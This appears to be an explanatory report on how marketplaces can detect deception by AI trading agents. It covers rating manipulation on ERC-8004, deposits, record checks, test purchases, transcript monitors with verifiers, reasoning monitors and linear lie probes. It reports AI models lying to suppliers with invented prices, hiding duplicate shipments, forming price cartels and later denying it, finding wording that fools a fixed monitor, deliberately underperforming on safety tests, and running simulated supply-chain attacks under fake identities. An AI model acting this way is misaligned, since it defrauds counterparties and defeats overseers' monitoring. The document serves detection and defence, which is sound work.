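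A seller can build up an honest record in order to commit one large fraud. Suppose an agent sells 100 phone cases for $10 each, delivers them all, then takes $5,000 for a camera that doesn't exist. If it can expect only $100 in profit from selling more phone cases, the risk of losing its reputation won't deter it. With a 90% chance of detection, a deposit that the agent loses if caught would have to exceed about $5,456 to deter the fraud. If the marketplace also held the $5,000 until the camera arrived, and refunded the buyer if it detected the fraud, a deposit of about $456 would be enough.

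Holding payment and raising the deposit with the price are the most direct defences against this fraud. It also helps to show buyers the value of past sales as well as their number, and to give less weight to old ratings. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) presents Cairn, a platform where agents rate the data sources, services and tools they use and attach evidence. Cairn gives older ratings less weight and treats short records with caution. A simple way to allow for short records is to add one imaginary good rating and one imaginary bad one to every record. An agent with three good ratings out of three then scores 80%, while one with 98 out of 100 scores 97%.

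Chard tested Cairn in simulations with participants who lied, colluded or posed as honest, and also used it to rate agents in a real deployment. Simulations can show whether a scoring rule withstands known attacks, but real attackers can adapt once they know the rule. None of these score adjustments would stop the camera fraud if the phone case sales were recent.

### Ratings on a public blockchain

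The largest public attempt to give agents portable reputations is *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a proposed standard for Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public records that many computers maintain jointly. It has three registries. One gives each agent an identifier, one collects ratings from its customers, and one records independent checks of its work. The checkers could repeat the work themselves, risking a deposit, or rely on hardware attestation.

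The *ERC-8004* proposal left deposits and penalties to other protocols. A participant in its discussion thread argued that a single built-in deposit scheme would not suit the varied uses of agents. The identity and rating registries launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. As of mid-May, the main networks had no confirmed registry for independent checks, so agents had little more than ratings to rely on.

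Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all registrations and ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
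| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing an agent's score past 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Ratings are easy to manipulate because anyone except an agent's owner or authorised operator can rate the agent without having bought anything, and an owner can get around the ban by opening a new account. The standard's built-in summary is a plain average, and the registry accepts almost any number as a rating. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, but a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. Even if the registry accepted only ratings from 0 to 100, the median agent would need just one more perfect rating to pass 90.

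Many of the numbers weren't comparable. Some reviewers entered an agent's revenue in dollars, and others used the same label for ratings out of 5 and out of 100.

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as Sybils if their accounts had received their first funds from the same source. A shared source doesn't prove a common owner, since a company might fund the accounts of many unrelated customers. But the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to long lists of agents, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

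In the deterrence condition, a good rating that costs less than a cent to fake adds almost nothing to V, so the laptop seller's deposit would have to be close to $667, apart from the cost of registering again. The median agent on Base whose payments the researchers could trace had received only $0.70, but this was still 259 times the cost of manipulating its score. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone lost money by relying on the ratings.

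The study covers only the first few months of a new system, but later figures also suggest that many registrations are empty. In October 2026, ASPERN, a company that tracks automated finance, listed 941,317 registrations on its website, and 22% of them had a readable description. Its count is unaudited and may cover more networks than the study. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that also found many registrations but little activity.

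Xiong and colleagues recommend four changes, which they haven't tested. Each rating would refer to a verifiable payment or task, the registry would cap the influence of each funding source, and reviewers would risk a deposit or have influence in proportion to what they have spent. The median would also replace the average, because an attacker can't control the median without supplying about half the ratings. But flagged accounts supplied 92.6% of the ratings on Base, so the median would help little there without the other measures.

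The original proposal was stricter. When an agent accepted a task, it had to authorise the customer to leave feedback. That would keep out ratings from strangers, but an agent could still authorise its friends, and a dishonest one might avoid authorising real customers.

### Penalising the principal

Losing a deposit or future sales penalises the people responsible for an AI agent, not the agent itself. The penalty can change the agent's conduct because those people can choose a different model, rewrite the instructions or check messages before the agent sends them. It is most likely to work when they told the agent to deceive buyers, or knew about the deception and did nothing.

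A deposit works less well when the agent deceives without instructions, as in the AISI case. In the laptop example, a deposit just above $567 removes the profit from lying but gives the seller almost no reason to spend money on preventing lies. Suppose the agent lies in 2% of sales without being told to, and a tool that costs $1 per sale would stop it. Each lie brings in $200 and costs about $200 in average penalties, so the seller gains nothing by buying the tool. The tool is worth buying only if the average penalty exceeds the gain by more than $50, since 2% of $50 is $1, and that requires a deposit of more than about $733. Marketplaces that want sellers to supervise their agents therefore need to set deposits higher than the level that makes lying unprofitable.

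A marketplace should also penalise whoever can fix the problem. If an operator's standing instructions make its agent exaggerate, a thousand sellers could lose their deposits before enough of them leave to affect the operator. A deposit from the operator would give it a direct reason to change the instructions. If a seller told the agent to lie, the seller should lose its deposit.

An operator could also tell the agent about the deposit and ask it to avoid losing the money. The agent might then behave more honestly, or it might try harder to avoid detection. There seems to be no published experiment on whether agents deceive less when their principals have money at stake. A marketplace could run one by requiring deposits of different sizes from randomly assigned groups of sellers and comparing how often independent inspections find false descriptions.

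Ramil and colleagues propose tying collateral to an agent's actions in advance, because an agent can empty a pool of funds before anyone settles a dispute. Collateral makes compensation more likely, but it doesn't stop the agent from taking the money. A spending limit or a delay before large payments would do more to prevent the loss.

### Whose record an updated agent inherits

An agent's record is useful if its past behaviour helps to predict its future behaviour. When a seller's agent switches to a new model, 1,000 honest sales made with the old model are weaker evidence of how the agent will behave. Ramil and colleagues warn that an operator could exploit this by secretly replacing the model.

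If every update erased an agent's record, an honest operator would be treated as a newcomer again each time it fixed a security flaw, so it might delay the fix. A dishonest operator could escape a bad record by installing a trivial update.

Chan and colleagues suggest that incident records could cover a single instance, a user, one version of a system or all its versions. A marketplace could use several of these levels at once. If a seller keeps telling its agents to lie, the incidents belong on the seller's record, whichever model the agents run on. If one version of a model misleads buyers for many sellers, the marketplace should warn buyers about that version, whichever seller uses it.

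Good and bad records also need different treatment. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal for linking an agent's ERC-8004 registrations on different blockchains, keeps penalties attached to the agent's identity even if its owner removes the registration where they occurred, but counts good ratings only while the registration stays linked. When an operator updates an agent's model, a marketplace could similarly keep all the operator's penalties but count 200 good ratings of the old model as, say, 20 until the new one has its own record. The operator would still benefit somewhat from its good name, and buyers would know to be more careful.

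ERC-8004 identifiers are transferable, so someone who buys an agent can acquire its ratings along with its name. A developer in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread objected that an agent may not perform the same after a sale. A marketplace that allows such transfers should tell customers that the owner has changed and require a new deposit before the agent trades again. It should also hold the old deposit until the deadline for complaints about the agent's earlier trades has passed. Otherwise, an owner could cheat several customers and sell the agent before they notice.

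## Judging from messages and records whether an agent is deceiving

Deposits and lost sales deter deception only if the marketplace has a good chance of detecting it. A marketplace normally can't look inside another company's agent, so it relies on the messages the agent sends, its own records of orders, payments and deliveries, and customers' complaints. These often show that a statement was false, but it takes more evidence to show that the agent deceived someone deliberately. The agent's operator may have the agent's written reasoning, which can show intent more directly.

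### A test for deliberate deception

A platform can treat a statement as deliberate deception if it meets four conditions:

- The statement is false.
- The agent had information to the contrary.
- The falsehood served the agent's goal.
- The agent stops making such statements when it has nothing to gain from them.

A false statement alone does not prove deception, since it may be an error. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* reports that for a time the model told customers to send their payments to a fake account. Error is a better explanation than fraud, because the shop would have lost the money.

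The condition about information also needs care, because models often get figures wrong by mistake. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from at that moment, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made up the false figure on purpose.

The conditions roughly match a formal definition that Ward and co-authors published in 2023, in which one agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe a false statement that the first agent does not believe. They define belief and intention by behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though the statement were true and would act differently if it observed that the statement was false. It intends an outcome if it would have been content to act differently had the outcome been guaranteed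 anyway.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) illustrates intention with a game between a defender, who is usually strong but occasionally weak, and an attacker who can't tell which. The attacker attacks only if the defender retreats, so the defender's best strategy is to stand its ground even when weak. If the attacker were never going to attack, the defender would switch to the honest strategy of retreating when weak. This shows that the defender bluffs to prevent an attack.

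The same reasoning applies to a buyer's agent that tells a wholesaler, "Your competitor charges $1 a can." If the agent stops mentioning the competitor when the wholesaler guarantees everyone the $1 price, the quote was a means of getting that price. An honest agent would also stop mentioning a real quote, so this shows deception only if there is also evidence that the quote was false and the agent had the real figure.

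| Condition | Closest part of the formal definition | What an outsider can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is false | The other party believes something false | Often, if someone other than the agent keeps a record of the fact |
| The agent had contrary information | The agent doesn't believe the statement | Sometimes, if the platform delivered the information or the agent mentioned it earlier |
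| The falsehood served its goal | The agent intended to cause the belief | Usually, by inference from what it stood to gain |
| The conduct changes without the incentive | The agent intended to cause the belief | Through repeated tests, but rarely from one conversation |

The formal definition requires the other party to be taken in, so it excludes lies that nobody believed. The test covers those lies, and a platform will want to act on them too. However, the test misses false beliefs created without a false statement, which the definition includes, as when a seller doesn't mention that a car was in a flood. Platforms can cover such cases by asking whether the overall impression was false, though this is harder to prove.

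### Comparing claims with records

The most reliable method is to compare what an agent says with a record it doesn't control. Suppose a seller's agent tells a buyer on Wednesday that a parcel left on Monday. The courier has no record of collecting it, and on Tuesday the marketplace sent the agent the courier's notice of a missed collection. The courier's record shows that the statement was false, and the time of the notice shows that the agent already had the correct information when it made the statement.

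Simulated businesses provide good examples of lies that records could expose. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models lied to suppliers. Each model did six runs, starting with $500 each time, and the three also competed at the same location in four games.

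In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier refused its request for a price of $1.00. Claude then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched the invented price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged. Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler charging $2.55 to match $2.45, and soon afterwards told another supplier that it already had the $2.45 price.

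A supplier who receives such a message sees only an ordinary sales negotiation, but a marketplace that processes both suppliers' invoices can see that no sale at $1.00 took place. It could tell the new supplier that the claim doesn't match its records without revealing what the other supplier charges.

Records can also reveal when an agent deceives by withholding information, without saying anything false. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had not charged it for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A supplier can find these losses by comparing deliveries with invoices.

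Lying wasn't necessary for success in the simulation:

| Model | Average final balance | Lied to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |

The models differ in ability, so the table doesn't show whether any of them would have earned less by telling the truth. Behaviour also varied between models from the same developer. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported fewer price cartels than with earlier models and no deceptive conduct. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* later described another Anthropic model inventing a lower quote from a competing distributor. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* points out that simulation results don't prove a model would behave the same way in a live business.

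Examining many records can help separate lies from errors. Suppose a platform finds 20 conversations in which an agent misquoted a price, and 18 of the mistakes favoured the agent. If honest mistakes were equally likely to go either way, 18 or more would favour the agent in only about 2 of every 10,000 sets of 20 mistakes. The platform should still look for an innocent cause of one-sided errors. For example, an agent with last year's price list will quote prices that are too low whenever prices have risen.

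Promises and denials are harder to judge. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Its posted prices prove that it broke the agreement, but it might have meant to keep it and then changed its mind. A denial of past conduct leaves less room for doubt because it can be compared with the agent's own messages. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Claude Opus 4.6 deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later. A platform should still check whether the agent had access to its old messages when it made the denial.

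Comparing messages with records can't expose a lie about something nobody recorded, such as a seller's reason for a low price. The records may also be wrong. Some simulated suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 are dishonest, so an agent can repeat a supplier's false claim in good faith.

### Vague answers and repeated questions

Some agents mislead without making a claim that anyone could check. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) studies this with a text version of the game Among Us. Most players are crewmates with tasks to complete, and the rest are impostors who secretly kill crewmates. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the survivors discuss whom they suspect and vote on whom to eject.

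Copies of the model Llama 3.2 played 1,100 games, with four to eight players in each. The rules gave impostors a reason to deceive, but nobody scripted their lies. Another model, Gemini, then sorted the deceptive statements into types:

| Type | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened" | 91.2% |
| Falsification | Claiming to have been in another room | 2.2% |
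| Concealment | Talking about tasks but omitting a killing nearby | 0.7% |
| Missing or unclear | An unfinished sentence | 6.0% |

Agents equivocated more in games with more ejections, which the researchers interpret as a response to suspicion. Games with more ejections also tend to have more discussion, so the agents may have equivocated more partly because they talked more. None of the types reliably predicted who won.

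The 91.2% figure is uncertain. On a sample of 50 statements, Gemini's labels matched the human labels 86% of the time, and the two humans agreed 73% of the time. The published categories also have no label for vague but honest remarks, so the study may have counted harmless vagueness as equivocation. It tested only one model, and the newer models in Vending-Bench stated precise false prices. A platform therefore has to look for both equivocation and outright false statements.

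Narrow questions make equivocation harder. If a buyer asks about the history of a car that was once flooded, the seller's agent can say that the owner kept up with servicing. If the buyer asks whether the car has ever been in a flood, the agent has to disclose the flood, lie or visibly avoid the question. A marketplace can require every seller to answer such questions on a form, which also creates a written record to compare with later evidence.

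Asking for the same fact in several ways can expose invented details. A supplier might ask an agent what it pays per can, what it pays for a case of 24, and the total and date of its last invoice. If the agent says it pays $0.95 a can, the case should cost $22.80 unless there is a bulk discount. The platform can also ask the questions in separate conversations, so the agent can't repeat an earlier answer.

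Honest agents contradict themselves too, so the platform needs a baseline. It could get one by asking the same agent about neutral facts, such as the dimensions of its products. An agent that contradicts itself on 4% of neutral questions but 30% of questions about competing quotes deserves a closer look.

Consistent answers to repeated questioning are weak evidence of honesty, because an agent can prepare its lies well. Claude Opus 5.5 calculated its false price list by applying nearly the same multiplier to every product, so the prices were consistent with one another. An agent can also save an invented figure in its notes and reuse it. An honest agent with a wrong product listing will give the same wrong answer every time. Nobody seems to have published a trial of repeated questioning on trading agents, and AISI's experiments with Mythos 5 showed how far a model's answers can differ from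 its conduct.

### Test transactions

A platform can learn more by creating a situation in which it already knows the correct answer. Shops have long used mystery shoppers this way. With agents, a platform can also repeat the same situation many times and change one detail, such as what the agent stands to gain.

Suppose a marketplace wants to test an agent that sells used laptops for their owners.

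1. The marketplace gives the agent laptops with worn batteries, along with inspection reports that say so.
2. Test buyers ask about the battery, using accounts that look like any other customer's.
3. In half of the conversations, chosen at random, the buyer hasn't decided whether to buy. In the other half, the buyer has already paid, can't get a refund, and wants to know whether to order a new battery.
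4. The marketplace counts how often the agent says that the battery is in good condition.

If the agent has misread the reports, it should make the false claim about equally often in both groups. Suppose it makes it in 18 of 100 conversations with undecided buyers and in 1 of 100 with buyers who have paid. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 experiments. The marketplace would then have evidence for all four conditions.

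Detecting rare deception takes many tests. If an agent lies in 1% of sales, 100 independent test purchases have a 63% chance of catching at least one lie, and a 95% chance takes about 300 purchases. A marketplace can't afford that many for every seller, so it might concentrate on widely used agents and those that customers complain about.

An agent that recognises a test may behave better during it. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at the University of Cambridge quoted by Futurism, says models now have a fairly good grasp of their situation, whereas earlier ones often didn't seem to realise they were AI. Test buyers should therefore have realistic histories and make real payments. The marketplace should state in its terms that it makes test purchases, and should cover sellers' costs, because it is misleading them about who the buyer is.

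A platform can first test its methods in a simulation. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) presents an open-source environment that Microsoft built partly to measure how vulnerable agents are to manipulation. In it, agents acting for invented customers and businesses search for one another, ask questions, negotiate and complete purchases. A platform could instruct some of the simulated sellers to lie and count how many of the lies its checks catch. It can't do this with live conversations, because nobody has a complete list of the lies in them.

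### Having a model read the transcripts

A language model can read far more conversations than human staff can. It can detect when an agent contradicts what it wrote fifty messages earlier, changes its story when challenged or invents a deadline to rush a buyer. But a well-written lie looks like a true statement, so the platform should also give the model the relevant records. If an agent falsely says that sodas are $1.00, a model that reads only that message can't detect that the price is false.

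The model can also make false accusations, sometimes with invented quotations. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, address this by adding a verifier that checks the monitor's work:

1. The monitor reads the full record of what an agent did, including its use of tools. It either reports no deception or makes an accusation.
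2. An accusation has three parts: the suspicious behaviour, the evidence, and an explanation of how the evidence supports the accusation.
3. A simple program checks that the behaviour and the evidence appear in the record, and rejects the accusation if they don't.
4. The verifier, another language model, reasons through whether the evidence supports the explanation and gives a score.
5. The researchers use the scores to train the monitor to make better accusations, and they penalise the agent for verified deception. They update the monitor faster than the agent, so that it can keep up with new forms of deception.

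In the ideal scoring system, the monitor gets +c for correctly exposing deception, 0 for correctly reporting none and −c for anything else. Li and colleagues proved that an imperfect verifier can still be good enough. Let ε be the largest amount by which its average score for any case differs from the correct one. When the agent is honest, a correct report then scores at least −ε and a false accusation at most −c + ε. The correct report scores higher as long as

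−ε > −c + ε, or ε < c/2

When the agent is deceptive, the gap between right and wrong answers is twice as large, so the same limit is enough. If the penalty also exceeds what the agent can gain by deceiving, every equilibrium is honest. An equilibrium is a state in which neither the agent nor the monitor could do better by changing its own behaviour.

They tested the method on three small models. In one setting, the agent played a professional who had made a mistake or had a hidden motive, and a user asked about it. The table shows how often the agents deceived the user after different kinds of training, as judged by GPT-5.6 Sol. On 480 samples, its judgements matched human labellers' 93.3% of the time.

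| Training | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| For task performance only | 93.4% | 76.7% | 30.9% |
| With a fixed monitor that gives a verdict | 86.7% | 80.0% | 80.1% |
| With a monitor and verifier, monitor not trained | 60.4% | 22.4% | 96.6% |
| With a monitor and verifier, monitor trained | 6.3% | 9.4% | 7.2% |

The figures in the last row have margins of error of 17 to 19 percentage points, so the differences between the three models in that row mean little. The gap between the last row and most of the others is much larger.

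When the monitor stayed fixed, deception fell at first, then rose sharply once the agent found wording that the monitor accepted. One agent earned secret commissions on expensive brands and told the user that it recommended them for their quality. Another admitted a mistake but presented a malicious act as an accident. Something similar could happen on a marketplace even if nobody trains an agent to evade the monitor. Sellers whose agents get flagged will change the instructions they give them, and sellers whose agents exaggerate without being flagged will keep theirs. A platform should therefore update its monitor regularly, using lies it discovered by other means.

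The simple program in step 3 was essential. In a test, the full verifier with Qwen3-8B approved about 2% of flawed accusations and rejected about 9% of valid ones. Without the program, it approved 51% of the flawed ones, and the agent went back to using a forbidden tool almost every time. A platform can easily use the same check to discard any accusation whose quotations don't match the transcript.

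A monitor can work even if it is less capable than the agent it watches. When a model with 3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) monitored the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent, the deception rate was 5.6%. This is encouraging for small platforms, although the agents in the experiment were far less capable than the best commercial ones.

The results don't transfer directly to a marketplace that deals with other companies' agents. Li and colleagues could retrain the agent, and their monitor had access to its full record, but a marketplace has access only to what happens on its site. The secret commissions, for example, would appear in the agent's internal record but perhaps not in its messages to the buyer. The experiment also shows why customer satisfaction is a poor substitute for monitoring. In the role-playing setting, a model that rated the quality of answers gave honest agents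 lower scores than agents trained only for performance, because the honest agents admitted their mistakes.

### Finding accounts that pose as independent

Reading one conversation at a time won't reveal that the same party is behind several accounts. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes tests in which an agent created fake identities and inserted malicious code into simulated open-source projects. The tests involved no real systems. As in the earlier AISI case, each identity might look harmless on its own.

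To find such groups, a platform looks for accounts that share unusual traits, such as a funding source, device fingerprint or registration time. It then checks whether the linked accounts act together, for example by praising the same sellers or answering the same critics within minutes of each other.

The platform has to allow for coincidence, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of accounts. Suppose 10,000 accounts have each reviewed 10 of the 1,000 products on a site. If they chose at random, the chance that any given pair had reviewed three or more of the same products would be less than one in 10,000. But there are about 50 million pairs, so around 4,200 of them would overlap that much by chance. If the platform looks only for pairs with six or more products in common, the expected number of chance matches falls to about 0.002.

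Real customers don't choose products at random. Thousands of them may review the same popular phone case, so the platform should give more weight to accounts having reviewed the same obscure products. Unrelated customers may also use the same shopping assistant, and their reviews could have similar wording and arrive at similar times because the same model wrote them. Similar wording is therefore weaker evidence of a common owner than a shared source of funds.

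Separate parties can also work together. Andon Labs reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six games it played against other models. The cartels' members were separate agents, so it would be a mistake to treat them as one party. Their messages to one another would show the agreement, but a platform that saw only prices might struggle to tell a cartel from agents responding in the same way to a rise in costs.

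This method is likely to miss a patient operator who gives each account its own funds, device and schedule. A system that combines answers from many agents can reduce the damage from deceptive ones without identifying them. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) proposes choosing the answer that agrees most closely with a large enough subset of the others. This relies on most of the agents being honest, so it fails if one party can supply the majority.

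### How many flags are correct

Suppose a marketplace monitors 100,000 conversations, of which 0.5% are deceptive. Its monitor catches 80% of the deceptive ones and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones.

- There are 500 deceptive conversations, and the monitor flags 400 of them.
- There are 99,500 honest conversations, and the monitor flags 1,990 of them.
- Of the 2,390 flags, 400 are correct, or about one in six.

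As with detecting agents among mostly human visitors, false alarms add up because most conversations are honest. If only 0.05% of conversations were deceptive, about one flag in 50 would be correct. If the marketplace used the monitor only on sellers who had received many complaints, and 10% of their conversations were deceptive, about four flags in five would be correct.

A second check on the flagged conversations can remove most of the false flags. If it has the same error rates as the monitor and its mistakes are independent of the monitor's, it will confirm 320 of the 400 correct flags and only about 40 of the 1,990 false ones, so about 89% of the remaining flags will be correct.

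Before any flags, the odds that a conversation is deceptive are 1 to 199. A deceptive conversation is 40 times as likely to be flagged as an honest one (80% against 2%), so each independent flag multiplies the odds by 40. One flag raises them to about 1 to 5, and two raise them to about 8 to 1.

Independence is the hard part. Two language models that read the same transcript may both mistake an unusual but honest sale for a scam. Suppose the second model still confirms 80% of the correct flags but also repeats half of the monitor's false alarms:

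| Checks | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct | Deceptive conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor only | 400 | 1,990 | 17% | 100 |
| Monitor and an independent check | 320 | 40 | 89% | 180 |
| Monitor and a check that repeats half its false alarms | 320 | 995 | 24% | 180 |

Checking an agent's messages against invoices or delivery records is more likely to be independent of a transcript monitor, because it uses different evidence. The marketplace can measure how independent the two checks are by having people review a random sample of flagged conversations and counting how often both checks make the same mistake. It should also have them review some conversations that neither check flagged, to find what both missed.

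Requiring two independent checks to agree raises the number of missed deceptions from 100 to 180, but it reduces the number of conversations staff must review from 2,390 to 360. At five minutes per conversation, the review would take 30 hours instead of about 200. If missing a deception would cause serious harm, as with a large payment, the marketplace could instead hold the transaction after one flag while it looks for more evidence.

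An honest agent with 200 conversations a month will get about four false flags on average and has a 98% chance of getting at least one. It would be very unlikely to get fifteen if each false alarm were independent. But an honest agent with an unusual way of writing might set off the monitor repeatedly, so the marketplace should compare the agent's claims with records before treating fifteen flags as proof of deception.

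## Monitoring an agent's reasoning and internal states

The companies behind an agent can see more of what it does than a marketplace can. The operator has its instructions to the agent and the agent's search results, and it can often read the reasoning the model writes before each answer. The host, the company whose computers run the model, can also record the model's activations, which are the numbers it calculates internally as it processes text.

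| | Counterparty | Operator | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages to the counterparty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions and tool results | No | Yes | Yes |
| Written reasoning | No | Often | Yes |
| Activations | No | Only if it is also the host | Yes |

An operator that runs a freely available model on its own servers is also the host, but an operator that rents a model from a developer normally gets only the model's text output.

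### Comparing the reasoning with the message

Suppose an agent selling a used laptop writes in its reasoning that the inspection report describes the battery as worn, but that the buyer will leave if told. It then tells the buyer that the battery is in good condition. The reasoning shows that the agent had the correct information and why it said something else. These are the parts of the test for intent that outsiders find hardest to establish.

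A monitor that checks an agent's messages for lies is usually another language model. It looks for facts in the agent's reasoning or tool results that contradict the message, and for a goal that the falsehood would serve. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested such a monitor for AISI. It read each conversation and the model's reasoning, but not the model's standing instructions, which would have revealed any order to lie. It then rated, on a scale from 0 to 10, its confidence that the model had lied, and the researchers counted 8 or more as a detection.

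One model had learned in training to treat every user as a woman and to deny doing so. When a user asked for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, the model reasoned that the user was female and chose the feminine word endings. When a user asked about this directly, it reasoned that it should deny having this information, then answered that it had none. Someone who saw only the answer, without the reasoning, would have no sign that it was dishonest.

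The researchers also had 31 models answer trivia questions, sometimes with instructions to lie. They scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. The monitor scored at least 0.9 on most models. It scored only 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which don't normally reason in writing before they answer. The most likely explanation is that a wrong answer without written reasoning could just be a mistake, though the models differ in other ways too.

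A plan to say something false in an agent's reasoning is strong evidence of deception, but innocent reasoning is weaker evidence of honesty, because the text may not reflect what produced the answer. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) used examples to teach models that a star marks the correct answer, then put the star on a wrong one. Some models chose the starred answer and justified it from the content of the question without mentioning the star. The researchers suggest that a model may not have access to the cause of its choice, in which case it isn't hiding anything. Reasoning can also contain convenient mistakes, as when Mythos 5 described the open-source maintainer as a simulated character.

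In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new model GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, as Gizmodo noted.

### How a linear probe works

A host can also look for signs of deception in the model's activations, a method that doesn't depend on what the model writes in its reasoning. The usual tool is a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that distinguished true from false statements with 94% accuracy, using activations from a middle layer of a small model.

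A real probe uses thousands of activations, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose a host collects three honest answers and three deceptive ones:

| Answer | First activation | Second activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest A | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Honest B | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| Honest C | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| Deceptive D | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Deceptive E | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Deceptive F | 5 | 5 | 0 |

1. The host averages each group. The honest average is (3, 6) and the deceptive average is (5, 4).
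2. From the honest average to the deceptive one, the first activation rises by 2 and the second falls by 2. This is the direction that separates the groups, so the score can simply be the first activation minus the second.
3. The host scores 1,000 other honest answers. If ten of them score above 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 gives a false alarm rate of 1%.
4. A new answer has activations of 6 and 5. It scores 1, so the probe flags it.

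Neither activation alone could separate honest from deceptive answers, because each takes the value 4 in both groups. Even with both, the probe misses one of the three deceptive answers, Answer F, which scores 0. A lower threshold would catch it but would also flag more of the honest answers.

Researchers often choose the weights with logistic regression, a standard method for separating two groups, and average the scores over all the tokens in an answer. Running a probe takes much less computation than running a second language model, because the host has already calculated the activations.

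### Apollo's probe

In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published an influential study of such a probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. Apollo's researchers paired each simple factual statement with two instructions, one to pretend to be honest and one to pretend to be deceptive. They discarded the activations from the end of each statement, where it becomes clear whether the statement is true, so the probe had to pick up the effect of the instruction.

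The probe also worked in situations very different from its training, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, was above 0.96. Guessing would give 0.5.

Apollo reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies at a false alarm rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the published code wrongly set the threshold from the pooled scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges each answer by its average token score. After they corrected this, the detection rate on a set of role-playing lies fell from 96% to 73.2%, which implies that the original threshold was too low and produced more false alarms than the stated 1%.

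A threshold is also reliable only for the kind of text the host used to set it. Cooney and colleagues set theirs using answers to ordinary requests, but Natarajan and colleagues cite evidence that these probes often flag harmless fiction and role-play. An agent that writes playful advertisements could therefore have a false alarm rate much higher than 1%.

### Kinds of lies that probes miss

Later researchers tested probes on more varied lies, many of them from Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of honest and deceptive answers. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), the collection sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. Detectors often fail on types of lies they weren't trained on, particularly when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie. According to EleutherAI, the collection inspired a July 2026 contest where 19 teams competed to build the best lie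 detector.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes on lies that models had been instructed to tell. The probes' average AUROC was 0.99 on new lies of the same type but 0.67 on other types. On one type, where a model chose a wrong answer because the user seemed to intend harm, the probes did no better than chance for two of the models. Mislabelled data may explain some of that failure. Cooney and colleagues had another model check part of this dataset, and it disagreed with 34% of the labels on answers marked as lies.

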